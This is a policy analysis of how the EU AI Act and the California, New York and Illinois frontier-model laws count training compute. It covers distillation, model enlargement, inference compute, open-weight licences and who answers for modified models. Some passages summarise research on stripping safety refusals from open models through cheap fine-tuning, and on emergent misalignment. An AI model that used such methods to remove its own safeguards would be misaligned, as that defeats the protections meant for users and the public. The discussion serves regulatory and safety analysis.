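The European Commission would use the middle row. Its rule on private synthetic data makes no exception for data from another company's model, but it excludes the compute used to train the teacher. B's model would be an ordinary general-purpose model, unless the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk.

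California, New York and Illinois would probably also exclude the compute used to train A's model, because B trained a new model instead of modifying A's. B's model would be far below 10^26 operations even if a court counted the compute used to generate the outputs from A's model.

A rule based on the teacher's compute would cover B's model in both the EU and the United States. Lowering the thresholds tenfold would cover it only in the EU, because its compute of 2.0 × 10^24 is above the lowered EU threshold of 10^24 but below the lowered US threshold of 10^25.

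Whether A agreed doesn't affect any of these calculations. If B accepted terms of service that forbid training other models on A's answers, A may be able to sue for breach of contract. Even if A won, B might have no duty to test its model for dangerous abilities. A's safety tests would be of limited use, because B's model may have learned those abilities without learning to refuse dangerous requests.

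EU law does make it harder for B to hide its use of A's model. In its public summary of training content, a provider must state whether it used synthetic data from other AI models and, if so, name them, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. B would have to name A's model or break the law. The three states require nothing similar in their transparency reports, and B would not have to produce one for this model anyway.

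A rule based on the teacher's compute would be hard for B to follow without A's cooperation, because B may not know how much compute A used. Regulators could solve this by publishing a list of models above the threshold, like the one the AI Act already requires for models with systemic risk. B would then only need to check whether A's model was on the list.

### Enlarging a trained model

A developer can also start a large model from a smaller one by copying the small model's parameters into part of the large one, adding new parameters, and continuing training. The large model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained.

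Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which this saved between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute. One method saved 44.7 per cent for BERT-Base and 22.5 per cent for GPT2-Medium, both hundreds of times smaller than today's leading models. The 76 per cent figure comes from DeiT-B, a model that classifies images. These results are a weak guide to how much compute a developer would save on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

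A developer who enlarges an existing model might try to count the original and the added training separately, so that each stays below the threshold. The Commission's Guidelines now prevent this by including the compute used to train any parameters that the developer reuses. The state laws probably do too, since adding parameters and training them looks like a "material modification".

An efficient method can also lower the total compute. To correct for this, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for enlarged models to 5 × 10^25 operations in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU or, more cautiously, to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24.

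This correction is probably not worth making. Ho and colleagues estimate that the necessary compute halves every eight months, so a 50 per cent saving equals eight months of ordinary progress, and a 76 per cent saving about 16 months. Lawmakers who want to account for savings of this size could lower the threshold for every model, without deciding which ones count as enlarged.

### More computation for each answer

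A model can often do better if it uses more compute to answer a question, which is called inference compute. It can write a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best. The extra inference compute can replace some training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos, drawing on earlier work by Epoch AI, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. Performance usually levels off after that. The exceptions are mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. In one mathematics test, ten times as many attempts improved the results as much as five times the training compute. Mathematics and coding suit this method because a program can often check whether an answer is right.

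One proposal is to convert the extra compute a model uses to answer requests into equivalent training compute and add that to its total. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might normally use about 10^11 to answer a request. If its developer lets it use 10^14, a thousand times as much, it would count as a model trained with about 10^26, which is well above the EU's threshold and roughly at the American one.

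No compute threshold in force counts the computation spent answering users. In the EU, the Commission could still designate a model that stays below the threshold for this reason.

The gap matters more now that reasoning models are common. The Center for Data Innovation wrote in August 2026 that much of a reasoning model's computation goes into answering each query, so training compute is a poor measure of these models.

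Pistillo and Villalobos think cost may limit the problem, because every answer becomes more expensive. The expense would add up for a chatbot with millions of users, but it might not deter an attacker who needs only one good answer. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one that uses a thousand times the computation costs about $10. GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each, which a criminal might be willing to pay.

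The more serious objection to counting inference compute is that the amount depends on who uses the model. One person may ask for a quick reply while another runs the same model for days. The developer cannot know the total before release, and may never know it if it releases the parameters. *Beyond Training* notes that the company that trains a model, the company that runs it and the person who uses it are often different, so a duty on the developer may fall on the wrong party. Monitoring every query would also intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs.

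*Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that major providers already use the basic technology for fifteen. But these methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill and resources. They largely don't cover people who run open models on their own computers.

Regulators could avoid much of this difficulty by testing a model with a fixed, large amount of inference compute. The result would show what the model can do with that amount, regardless of how much most users use. This would test capability, though, and developers could run the test only once they had a model.

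### Why not count everything?

Together, the corrections would make the law cover almost every model, though each looks reasonable alone. If a developer distils a model, enlarges it and lets it use a thousand times the normal inference compute, applying the corrections in turn would lower the American threshold tenfold, then by half, then 100-fold, to 5 × 10^22 operations. That is below the level at which the EU usually considers a model general-purpose. The savings probably overlap, and the experiments behind them tested each technique separately, so nobody knows what the combined correction should be.

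*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unnamed company's submission on the Commission's draft rules, also objects to the record-keeping, saying it is "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute behind the parts of a synthetic dataset that end up in training. But the Commission's rule also counts discarded samples, so providers do not have to separate out the parts they used, and approximate figures are enough. A developer that generates its own data can estimate the compute by multiplying twice the model's active parameters by the number of tokens, so "infeasible" seems too strong, though a developer that buys the data may have to guess.

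The company's warning about safety work is more convincing. If every operation counts, a developer just below the threshold may put off a small safety update. This would affect only models very close to the threshold, since an update that uses 1 per cent of the original compute can push a model over only if its total is already within about 1 per cent of the limit. Counting fine-tuning only above a minimum, such as Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 per cent, would remove the problem. It would also spare regulators from tracking small changes to the more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama that Hugging Face listed at the end of 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos would add up successive rounds of fine-tuning, so a developer could not avoid having a large round counted by splitting it into small ones.

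### Avoidance and ordinary engineering

A developer deliberately avoids a threshold if it chooses a method to stay below the legal limit and would have chosen differently without the law. Using the same method because it is cheaper or faster is ordinary engineering. The resulting models can be identical, so outsiders usually cannot infer the developer's motive from the model or its compute total. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training comes out about 6 per cent below the EU's threshold, but that is no evidence of why DeepSeek chose that amount.

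The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that the EU's threshold encourages companies to optimise models to fall below it without making them less dangerous. Her prediction is plausible, but while Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could use each technique to avoid regulation, they give no example of one doing so.

There is good evidence that developers use these methods to save money rather than to stay under compute thresholds. Researchers described distillation in 2015 and kickstarting in 2018, years before any government adopted a compute threshold. The methods also make models cheaper to train or run, whether or not those models are near a threshold.

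The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody avoids the thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU nor the US system had an independent technical way to check whether developers had used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

Lawmakers could prohibit deliberate avoidance, as some tax laws do, and punish a company whose internal documents revealed it. But such a rule would not cover a company that distilled a dangerous model only to save money.

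## What do the laws require of developers who release their models openly?

The EU excuses developers of open models from three duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois have no exemption for open models, but the leading open models of 2026 probably fall outside all three state laws because they took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

A developer that relies on an exemption for open models can lose it by changing the licence. If the model is too small for the law to cover, the developer can use any licence. The table shows when the licence matters in the EU.

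| Training compute | Duties with a qualifying open licence | Duties with any other licence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^22 FLOP | Usually none | Usually none |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Copyright policy and summary of training content | The same two, plus technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model and, for providers outside the EU, a representative in the EU |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | All the general duties and the systemic-risk duties | The same |

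### What the EU exemption removes

The AI Act's exemption for open models is in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). The European Commission says the exemption exists because open models can contribute to research and economic growth, and because a provider that publishes its model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use is already being transparent.

The second reason also explains why two duties remain. Published parameters reveal little about the training data or how the provider handled copyright. The provider must therefore still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy, which includes respecting publishers' refusals to allow data mining of their work.

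The same reasoning casts doubt on part of the exemption. An open provider can skip the technical documentation, which describes how the model was trained and tested and includes the test results. Nobody can learn this by downloading the parameters, and outsiders can run their own tests only after the release.

### Which licences qualify?

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the provider loses the exemption. The European Commission lists four kinds of clause that disqualify a licence:

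- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on passing on the model or its components
- a requirement to get a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A licence can require users to credit the developer, or to share modified versions on the same terms. It can also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. A ban on developing weapons would probably meet these conditions, but a ban on using the model to train a competitor's model probably would not, because it protects the developer's business.

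The provider also can't charge for the model. The Commission counts it as charging if academics can use the model for free but businesses must pay, or if users must buy support to get the model. A provider that offers its model only on its own website is charging if visitors must pay or see paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless the provider needs the data purely for security and gains nothing commercially. But a provider may sell optional support, or a premium version with extra features, as long as the open model remains free and usable without them. Sales between microenterprises, the EU's smallest class of company, do not count as charging.

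### Three model families

Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 are examples of how these conditions apply. By the 6ND formula, every open model in the table took between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP to train, so its developer's duties depend on the licence. Llama 3.1 405B took more than 10^25 FLOP and could not use the exemption under any licence.

| Models | Licence | Most important condition | Does the licence qualify? |
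|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (Meta) | Llama 3.1 Community License | A company with more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence | No |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | Anyone who redistributes the model must keep the legal notices and mark changed files | Yes |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | MIT licence with one added clause | A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2" | Probably |

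Meta's clause closely matches one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying restriction. It affects only a few of the world's largest technology companies, but the Commission makes no exception for clauses that affect few users. Llama 4's use policy goes further and withholds rights to the multimodal models (which take images as well as text) from people and companies based in the EU. That restriction would also fail the access condition.

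Moonshot's clause also depends on the number of users, but it only requires crediting the model, which the Commission allows. The clause would fit the rules better if it applied to products of every size.

Models in the same family can have different licences. Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5, the generation before Qwen3, under Apache 2.0. But it limited the 3-billion-parameter model to non-commercial use and required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to get a separate licence for the 72-billion-parameter model. The licences for these two models would not qualify.

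All the models in the table came out before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

### How the state duties apply to published parameters

The three state laws define "deploying" a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing a model's parameters fits this definition. None of the three laws has an exception for open models, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA (a database of AI laws), the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the final text of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly.

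| Duty | Which frontier developers have it | What changes when the parameters are public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | All | The report is due by the day of release and must include any general restrictions on use, such as those in the licence |
| Follow a risk framework | Large ones | The framework must cover the decision to release, but the developer cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded |
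| Describe how it secures parameters | Large ones | The duty covers only "unreleased" parameters, so it no longer applies to that model |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | The duty continues, but the developer may never learn about an incident |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All | Nothing |

Incident reporting is the requirement that changes the most in practice when a model is released openly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check its records for misuse, but a developer of an open model has no records of what people do with their copies and might first hear of an attack from the news. Governor Hochul recognised part of this problem in the memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She wrote that if an unrelated party had modified a model, the developer's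 incident report "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge". The amending bill does not include this statement, but it lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

Illinois requires a large developer to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. For an open model this period may never end, because the developer cannot withdraw every copy.

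A developer might avoid the transparency report in Illinois by releasing a model under a research-only licence, because the state does not count a release as deployment if its primary purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. California and New York leave out the word "researching". In the EU, a developer that used such a licence would lose its exemption. The developer's case in Illinois would be weak if anyone could download the parameters without saying why they wanted them.

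California's SB 53 omits a shutdown requirement that had worried open developers. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics called a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That objection was weaker by the time of the veto because the bill's final text applied the requirement only to copies under the developer's control.

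### Universities and non-profits

Of the three states, only New York has an academic exemption. The New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium based in the state. A Massachusetts university that released a frontier model in New York would not be exempt, nor would a non-profit laboratory in Manhattan.

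SB 53 and SB 315 don't exempt universities, but Illinois limits its duties to nongovernmental bodies, so public universities may fall outside its law. In California, Stanford University has far more than the $500 million in annual revenue that the law sets as its threshold, so if it trained a frontier model, the law's wording would make it a large frontier developer with the full set of duties.

This hardly matters while 10^26 operations cost tens of millions of dollars, but it could matter later. SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California, to give researchers more computing power. Unlike New York, which exempted its academic cluster, California did not exempt CalCompute.

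Non-profits get no exemption in any of the three states. Most would have too little revenue to owe more than the lighter duties.

### Federal proposals and the White House exemption

The two House proposals define frontier developers by training compute and money, regardless of how they release their models. The Great American AI Act's revenue minimum would leave out many non-profits, but the FRONTIER Act has no such minimum for its lowest tier.

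A Senate draft bill would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government would have to block an open model before its release, because a later order to the developer would not remove the copies that others already had.

The clearest American exemption for open models is in the voluntary guidelines for testing powerful models before release, which the White House finished in August 2026. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the guidelines exempt American companies' open models. According to Ramkumar's sources, the White House asks developers to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art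 hacking abilities.

This exemption is hard to justify. An open model that is months behind the leading models at hacking would not need it, because it would not meet the test of ability. The exemption affects only American open models that are among the best in the world at hacking, and testing before release matters most for those models.

### How far each law reaches abroad

The EU AI Act applies to foreign developers who let Europeans download their open models, because the European Commission counts a download as a way of placing a model on the EU market. A Chinese company that does this, for example, becomes a provider with duties under the Act.

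The exemption makes the law harder to enforce against foreign providers of qualifying open models, because they need no representative in the EU. The Commission may therefore have nobody in Europe to contact about a provider's copyright policy. A provider must still appoint a representative if its model poses systemic risk, so Moonshot probably needs one for Kimi K3.1 Pro regardless of the licence.

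Open release extends the reach of New York's act, because a model could be "operating" in the state if a local company downloaded it and ran it there. The company itself would have no duties, since businesses that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If a foreign developer ignored the law, nobody in New York would have to publish a report on the model.

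California's law has no clause limiting it to models with a connection to the state, as Morrison Foerster notes. This could make it easier to challenge, though it may seem to give the law a broader reach. New York's act has such a limit, which MultiState suggests may help it survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. In Illinois, large developers must file a disclosure statement only if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in the state. The law's other duties have no such limit.

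New York and Illinois can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a disclosure statement. That is $365,000 a year, which a large foreign company could easily afford. The states have little reason to test their powers over foreign developers while Chinese open models stay below the laws' threshold.

### The case for lighter treatment

Many businesses want governments to leave open models alone. In an open letter of 24 July 2026, hosted by Microsoft, the signatories urge American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, arguing that downloadable models widen access and give users more control. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, says open models lower costs across many industries, according to Dille's *Trade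 group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026). Lower costs are a real benefit, but these groups' members buy or sell AI, and their support is not evidence about safety.

A better argument is that outsiders can scrutinize open models. Because DeepSeek had published V4-Pro's parameters, CAISI could test the model itself and show that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks understated the model's lag. Independent researchers can also study an open model's internal workings, which they usually can't do with a closed one. The argument's weakness is that this scrutiny comes after release. If CAISI had found a dangerous ability, DeepSeek could not have taken back the copies people had downloaded.

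If American rules made open release too expensive, users might switch to Chinese models, which American regulators can barely influence. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open models and proposes a safe harbour for open releases, meaning legal protection for developers that meet set conditions. Congress is considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Competition from China is a good reason to keep the duties cheap, but not to remove the states' short transparency report, which costs very little to write.

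### The case for stricter treatment

Anyone who has a model's parameters can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned Meta's model on one graphics processor for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests on two tests. A company that serves a closed model can block a user or add a new filter when it discovers such an attack.

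Developers can make open models safer by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. The method is less suited to preventing hacking, because models learn much of that skill from ordinary programming data.

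Defenders of open models reply that critics should count only the harm that openness adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, calls this added harm marginal risk. It finds that earlier research had mostly failed to establish how much an open model helps an attacker who already has closed models and web search. The argument is strong for a model well behind the leaders, but much weaker for an open model that equals them, since an attacker would otherwise have to get past a closed model's safeguards.

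The state laws contain a version of this test. They exclude risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a competitor's open model, to show that its own model adds no risk. Without this limit, developers could use each open release to justify the next.

### Should openness change the threshold?

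The arguments for openness do not support raising the threshold for open models, which would mean examining fewer of them. Research and competition benefit from a model's release, and a developer can still release a model after testing it. The EU's reasoning therefore justifies, at most, reducing the paperwork for developers of open models.

The case for lowering the threshold is better, because an open model is harder to control than an equally capable closed one. If the states used a threshold of 10^25 operations for open models, their laws would cover Llama 3.1 405B and probably Kimi K3.1 Pro. But American developers would be much more likely than Chinese ones to comply. Many of the newly covered models would also be months behind closed models that people can already use.

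The most convincing option is to keep the same compute threshold for open and closed models but change the test. Compute only determines which models to examine, and the examination can depend on how the developer plans to release the model. A developer that intends to publish its model's parameters could first fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and then measure what it can do, while one that keeps its model closed could give more weight to its filters and monitoring. The three state laws let developers choose their tests, so a large company whose framework allowed it could release an open model after testing it only with its safeguards in place.

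## Who is responsible for a model that others modify or run on their own machines?

In the EU, the original developer stays responsible for the model it released, and a company that modifies the model becomes its provider only if the modification is very large. A private person who runs a copy at home has no duties under the rules for general-purpose models. American state laws place duties on whoever trained a frontier model, but leave it unclear whether fine-tuning someone else's model counts as training one.

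A software company might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on medical texts and publish the result, and a private person might then run that version on a powerful computer at home. The table shows the legal duties of each.

| Who | EU, if the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP | California, if the original took 3 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | The general duties and the systemic-risk duties | A transparency report and incident reports, plus a framework if its revenue exceeds $500 million |
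| Company that fine-tunes the model | None as a model provider, unless the fine-tuning used more than 10^25 FLOP | Disputed |
| Person at home | None | None |

### The one-third rule

The AI Act's preamble says that fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the person who fine-tuned it becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission decided that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

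The Commission made the threshold relative because fine-tuning a large model takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one on the same data. If a company retrains all the parameters of an ordinary language model, the parameter count cancels out of the 6ND formula, and only the amounts of data matter. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need to train it on more than 5 trillion to exceed the threshold. A company that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens would reach one five-thousandth of the threshold.

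A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The exemption for open models can remove some of these duties. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full systemic-risk duties.

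When the modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model posed systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it did not. The second threshold can be very strict. For an original model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, it is about half a per cent of the training compute instead of a third.

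The rule matters most for open-weight models. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service, the developer usually keeps the parameters on its own servers. The Commission considers control over the parameters an important factor in deciding who modified the model, so the developer may remain the only provider.

### The same modification to two models

If a company adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training to someone else's model, the company's legal position depends on how much compute was used to train the original.

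| | Larger original | Smaller original |
|---|---|---|
| Original training compute | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| A third of the original | 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Modification as a share of the original | 17% | 56% |
| Does the company become a provider? | No | Yes |
| Combined compute | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

The company that modifies the larger model has no provider duties if it knows or can estimate the original model's training compute. If it can't, the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies. Its modification used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk. Two companies could therefore do identical work on the same model and have very different duties because only one could estimate the original compute.

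The company that modifies the smaller model becomes a provider, but it is less clear whether its model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission's section on modifiers applies that presumption only when the original model was already in the systemic-risk class, and this one was not. But the Commission's counting rules include the compute used to produce any parameters that a developer reuses, which brings the total to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, above the Article 51 threshold. The better view is that the presumption applies, so the company must notify the Commission and can try to rebut the presumption.

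An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), stated this outright. A modifier would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if the original compute plus its own exceeded 10^25 FLOP and it knew or should have known the original figure. The reason was that nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk. The draft would also have covered the company with the larger model, because the draft set a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP for modifying any systemic-risk model.

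The final Guidelines omit the draft's explicit rule on adding the modification's compute to the original model's, which creates a gap for smaller modifications. If a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the model that took 9 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the systemic-risk threshold, but nobody clearly has the resulting duties. The company is not a provider under the one-third test, because its modification used only 22 per cent of the original compute, and the original developer never reached 10^25. This can happen with any original model that took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training.

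### Small changes that alter risk

The Commission believes that few modifications currently use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, but it expects the number to grow as companies spend more on modifying models. Its FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The Commission intended this so that most companies could build on existing models without much paperwork.

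The main criticism is that the amount of compute used for a modification is a poor measure of how much it changes a model's risk. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, point to research on "emergent misalignment", in which even minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. They also describe an organisation that deliberately fine-tunes a model on hate speech. In a real case, Lermen and colleagues removed Llama 2's refusals for under $200. At the lowest rental price in Clark's cost estimates, $200 buys less than 2 × 10^20 operations, under 1 per cent of even the lower fixed threshold.

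Some modifications use no training compute, such as giving a model new instructions or connecting it to documents that it searches before answering. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that did both with GPT-4 and sold the result under a new name. The company concluded that it was not a model provider because its changes did not significantly alter the model's risk. That seems right for an office chatbot, but Hacker and Holweg would disagree if the documents came from a nuclear regulator.

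One proposal would keep the one-third threshold and add "consequence scanning", a short structured check of what could go wrong. If the check revealed a major risk, the modifier would become a provider however little compute it had used. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the check, but fine-tuning on data known to be heavily biased would fail. The proposal addresses the right problem, but many small companies and hobbyists would have to do the check, and people who remove safeguards on purpose are the least likely to do it honestly.

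Another option is to measure how much a modification changes the model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses comparing a model's range of abilities, or its answers to individual questions, before and after the modification. This is closer to what the Commission says it cares about than a count of operations is, but it requires testing the model.

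The Commission could already act against a small but dangerous modification, because the test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. But the FAQ mentions only the one-third figure, so a company below it would reasonably expect the Commission not to act.

### Who answers for a modification below a third?

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds no explicit answer in the Act or the Guidelines, but reads them as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, so Orrick advises providers to write reporting duties, audit rights and compensation for fines into their contracts.

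That can work when a provider licenses its model to known customers. The developer of an open model usually doesn't know who is fine-tuning the model, and could lose the open-source exemption by imposing strict contract terms. Hacker and Holweg argue that it makes no sense to hold the original provider responsible for fine-tuning that it often cannot know about. Their view is more realistic for open models, but it could leave nobody obliged to document or test a modification below the threshold.

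The original provider of a model with systemic risk still has to consider such modifications in advance. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the risk. This implies that the provider's risk assessment should cover smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals from the open model in the example.

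It is also unclear whether a company must add up several small modifications made over time, and Orrick advises keeping a running total in case it must. Sources also disagree about branding. Orrick suggests, as do Hacker and Holweg, that a company may become the provider if it releases a model under its own name or trademark, however much compute it used. The Commission's FAQ suggests otherwise, and the branding rule would turn many companies that have barely changed a model into providers.

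### Does fine-tuning make a company a frontier developer in California?

A company might download a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with another 10^22. The text of SB 53 in AGORA defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who, for that model, "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the law's technical specifications.

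On a broad reading, the company is a frontier developer. Fine-tuning is a kind of training, and the law's counting clause adds the original training run to any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The clause does not require the same company to have done both. According to Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, the law seems to call for this combined count. Nelson Mullins, in its *California SB 53* compliance guide, likewise tells companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimate the cumulative compute.

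On a narrow reading, the company is not a frontier developer because it used only 10^22 operations itself. Otherwise, the words "the person has used" would add very little to the definition. The legislature's stated wish to spare smaller companies also supports this reading, as does SB 53's lack of the separate fine-tuning threshold that the vetoed SB 1047 had. Supporters of the broad reading can reply that the technical specifications include the counting clause, which adds the compute from the original training run.

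The narrow reading fits the text better, and it avoids treating a company that slightly adjusts a model like the company that built it. But it could leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds another 6 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company has used more than 10^26.

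The broad reading would have odd results for large companies in other industries. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models and has more than $500 million in revenue. If Airbnb fine-tuned a frontier model for customer service, it would have to publish a full safety framework. The Qwen3 models are too small for this to happen now. By the 6ND formula, Qwen3-235B-A22B took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, so Airbnb would have to add more than 9 × 10^25 to reach the threshold. The dispute will matter more once someone publishes an open model above the threshold.

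Curl suggests counting all the computation but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Curl expects the state's Department of Technology to make the change, but SB 53 only allows the department to recommend changes to the legislature.

SB 53 does not appear to hold the original developer responsible when outsiders modify its model. A developer owes a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and it does not deploy another company's version. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* similarly finds that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not make developers liable for what others do downstream. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* objects that the law does appear to hold the developer responsible, and proposes a sentence to rule this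 out. The concern looks overstated, though adding the sentence would do no harm.

### What changes when a model runs on someone else's machine

A developer cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies of its model, including those on home computers. It can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one.

Incident reporting therefore depends on what other people tell the developer. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must keep track of serious incidents, but the home user has no duty under the model rules to report them to the provider. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by letting members of the public report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so a victim or security researcher could report one even if the developer didn't know about it.

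The Commission's power to recall a model has a similar weakness, because the provider can delete the files from its download page but not from private computers.

Running a model on a customer's machines does not by itself reduce the developer's duties in the EU. If a developer first supplies its model by copying it onto a customer's own servers, the Commission considers the model placed on the market, just as if the developer had offered it online. The developer also knows who this customer is, unlike an anonymous downloader, and can use the contract to require updates, incident reports or deletion.

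The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models do not apply to a company that uses its own model purely internally, as long as the use is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A company that trains a model only to sort its old meeting notes would probably be exempt. If it used the model to run a service for customers or rank its employees, the Commission would treat the model as placed on the market, and the duties would apply. The Act's preamble adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, even if they are only used internally.

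This internal-use rule does not turn ordinary users into providers. A company that downloads someone else's model and runs it unchanged in its own offices is normally a "deployer", which Hacker and Holweg describe as a professional user. Someone who runs the model at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

### Laws that apply whatever the compute

The Commission's Guidelines do not affect liability law. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may have to pay for harm that defects cause. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Even a company that is not a provider under the AI Act may be liable under general tort law.

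Hacker and Holweg suggest deciding who caused the harm by running the same test on the original and modified models. If only the modified model produces the harmful answer, the modification probably caused the harm. Open release makes this test easier because a court's expert can download the original.

Someone who modifies a model can also come under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a person whose modification produces a high-risk system may become that system's provider. This could apply to a company that adapted an open model to screen job applicants, regardless of how much compute it used. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the original provider of a high-risk system must now cooperate with a company that takes over as provider, including by disclosing known faults.

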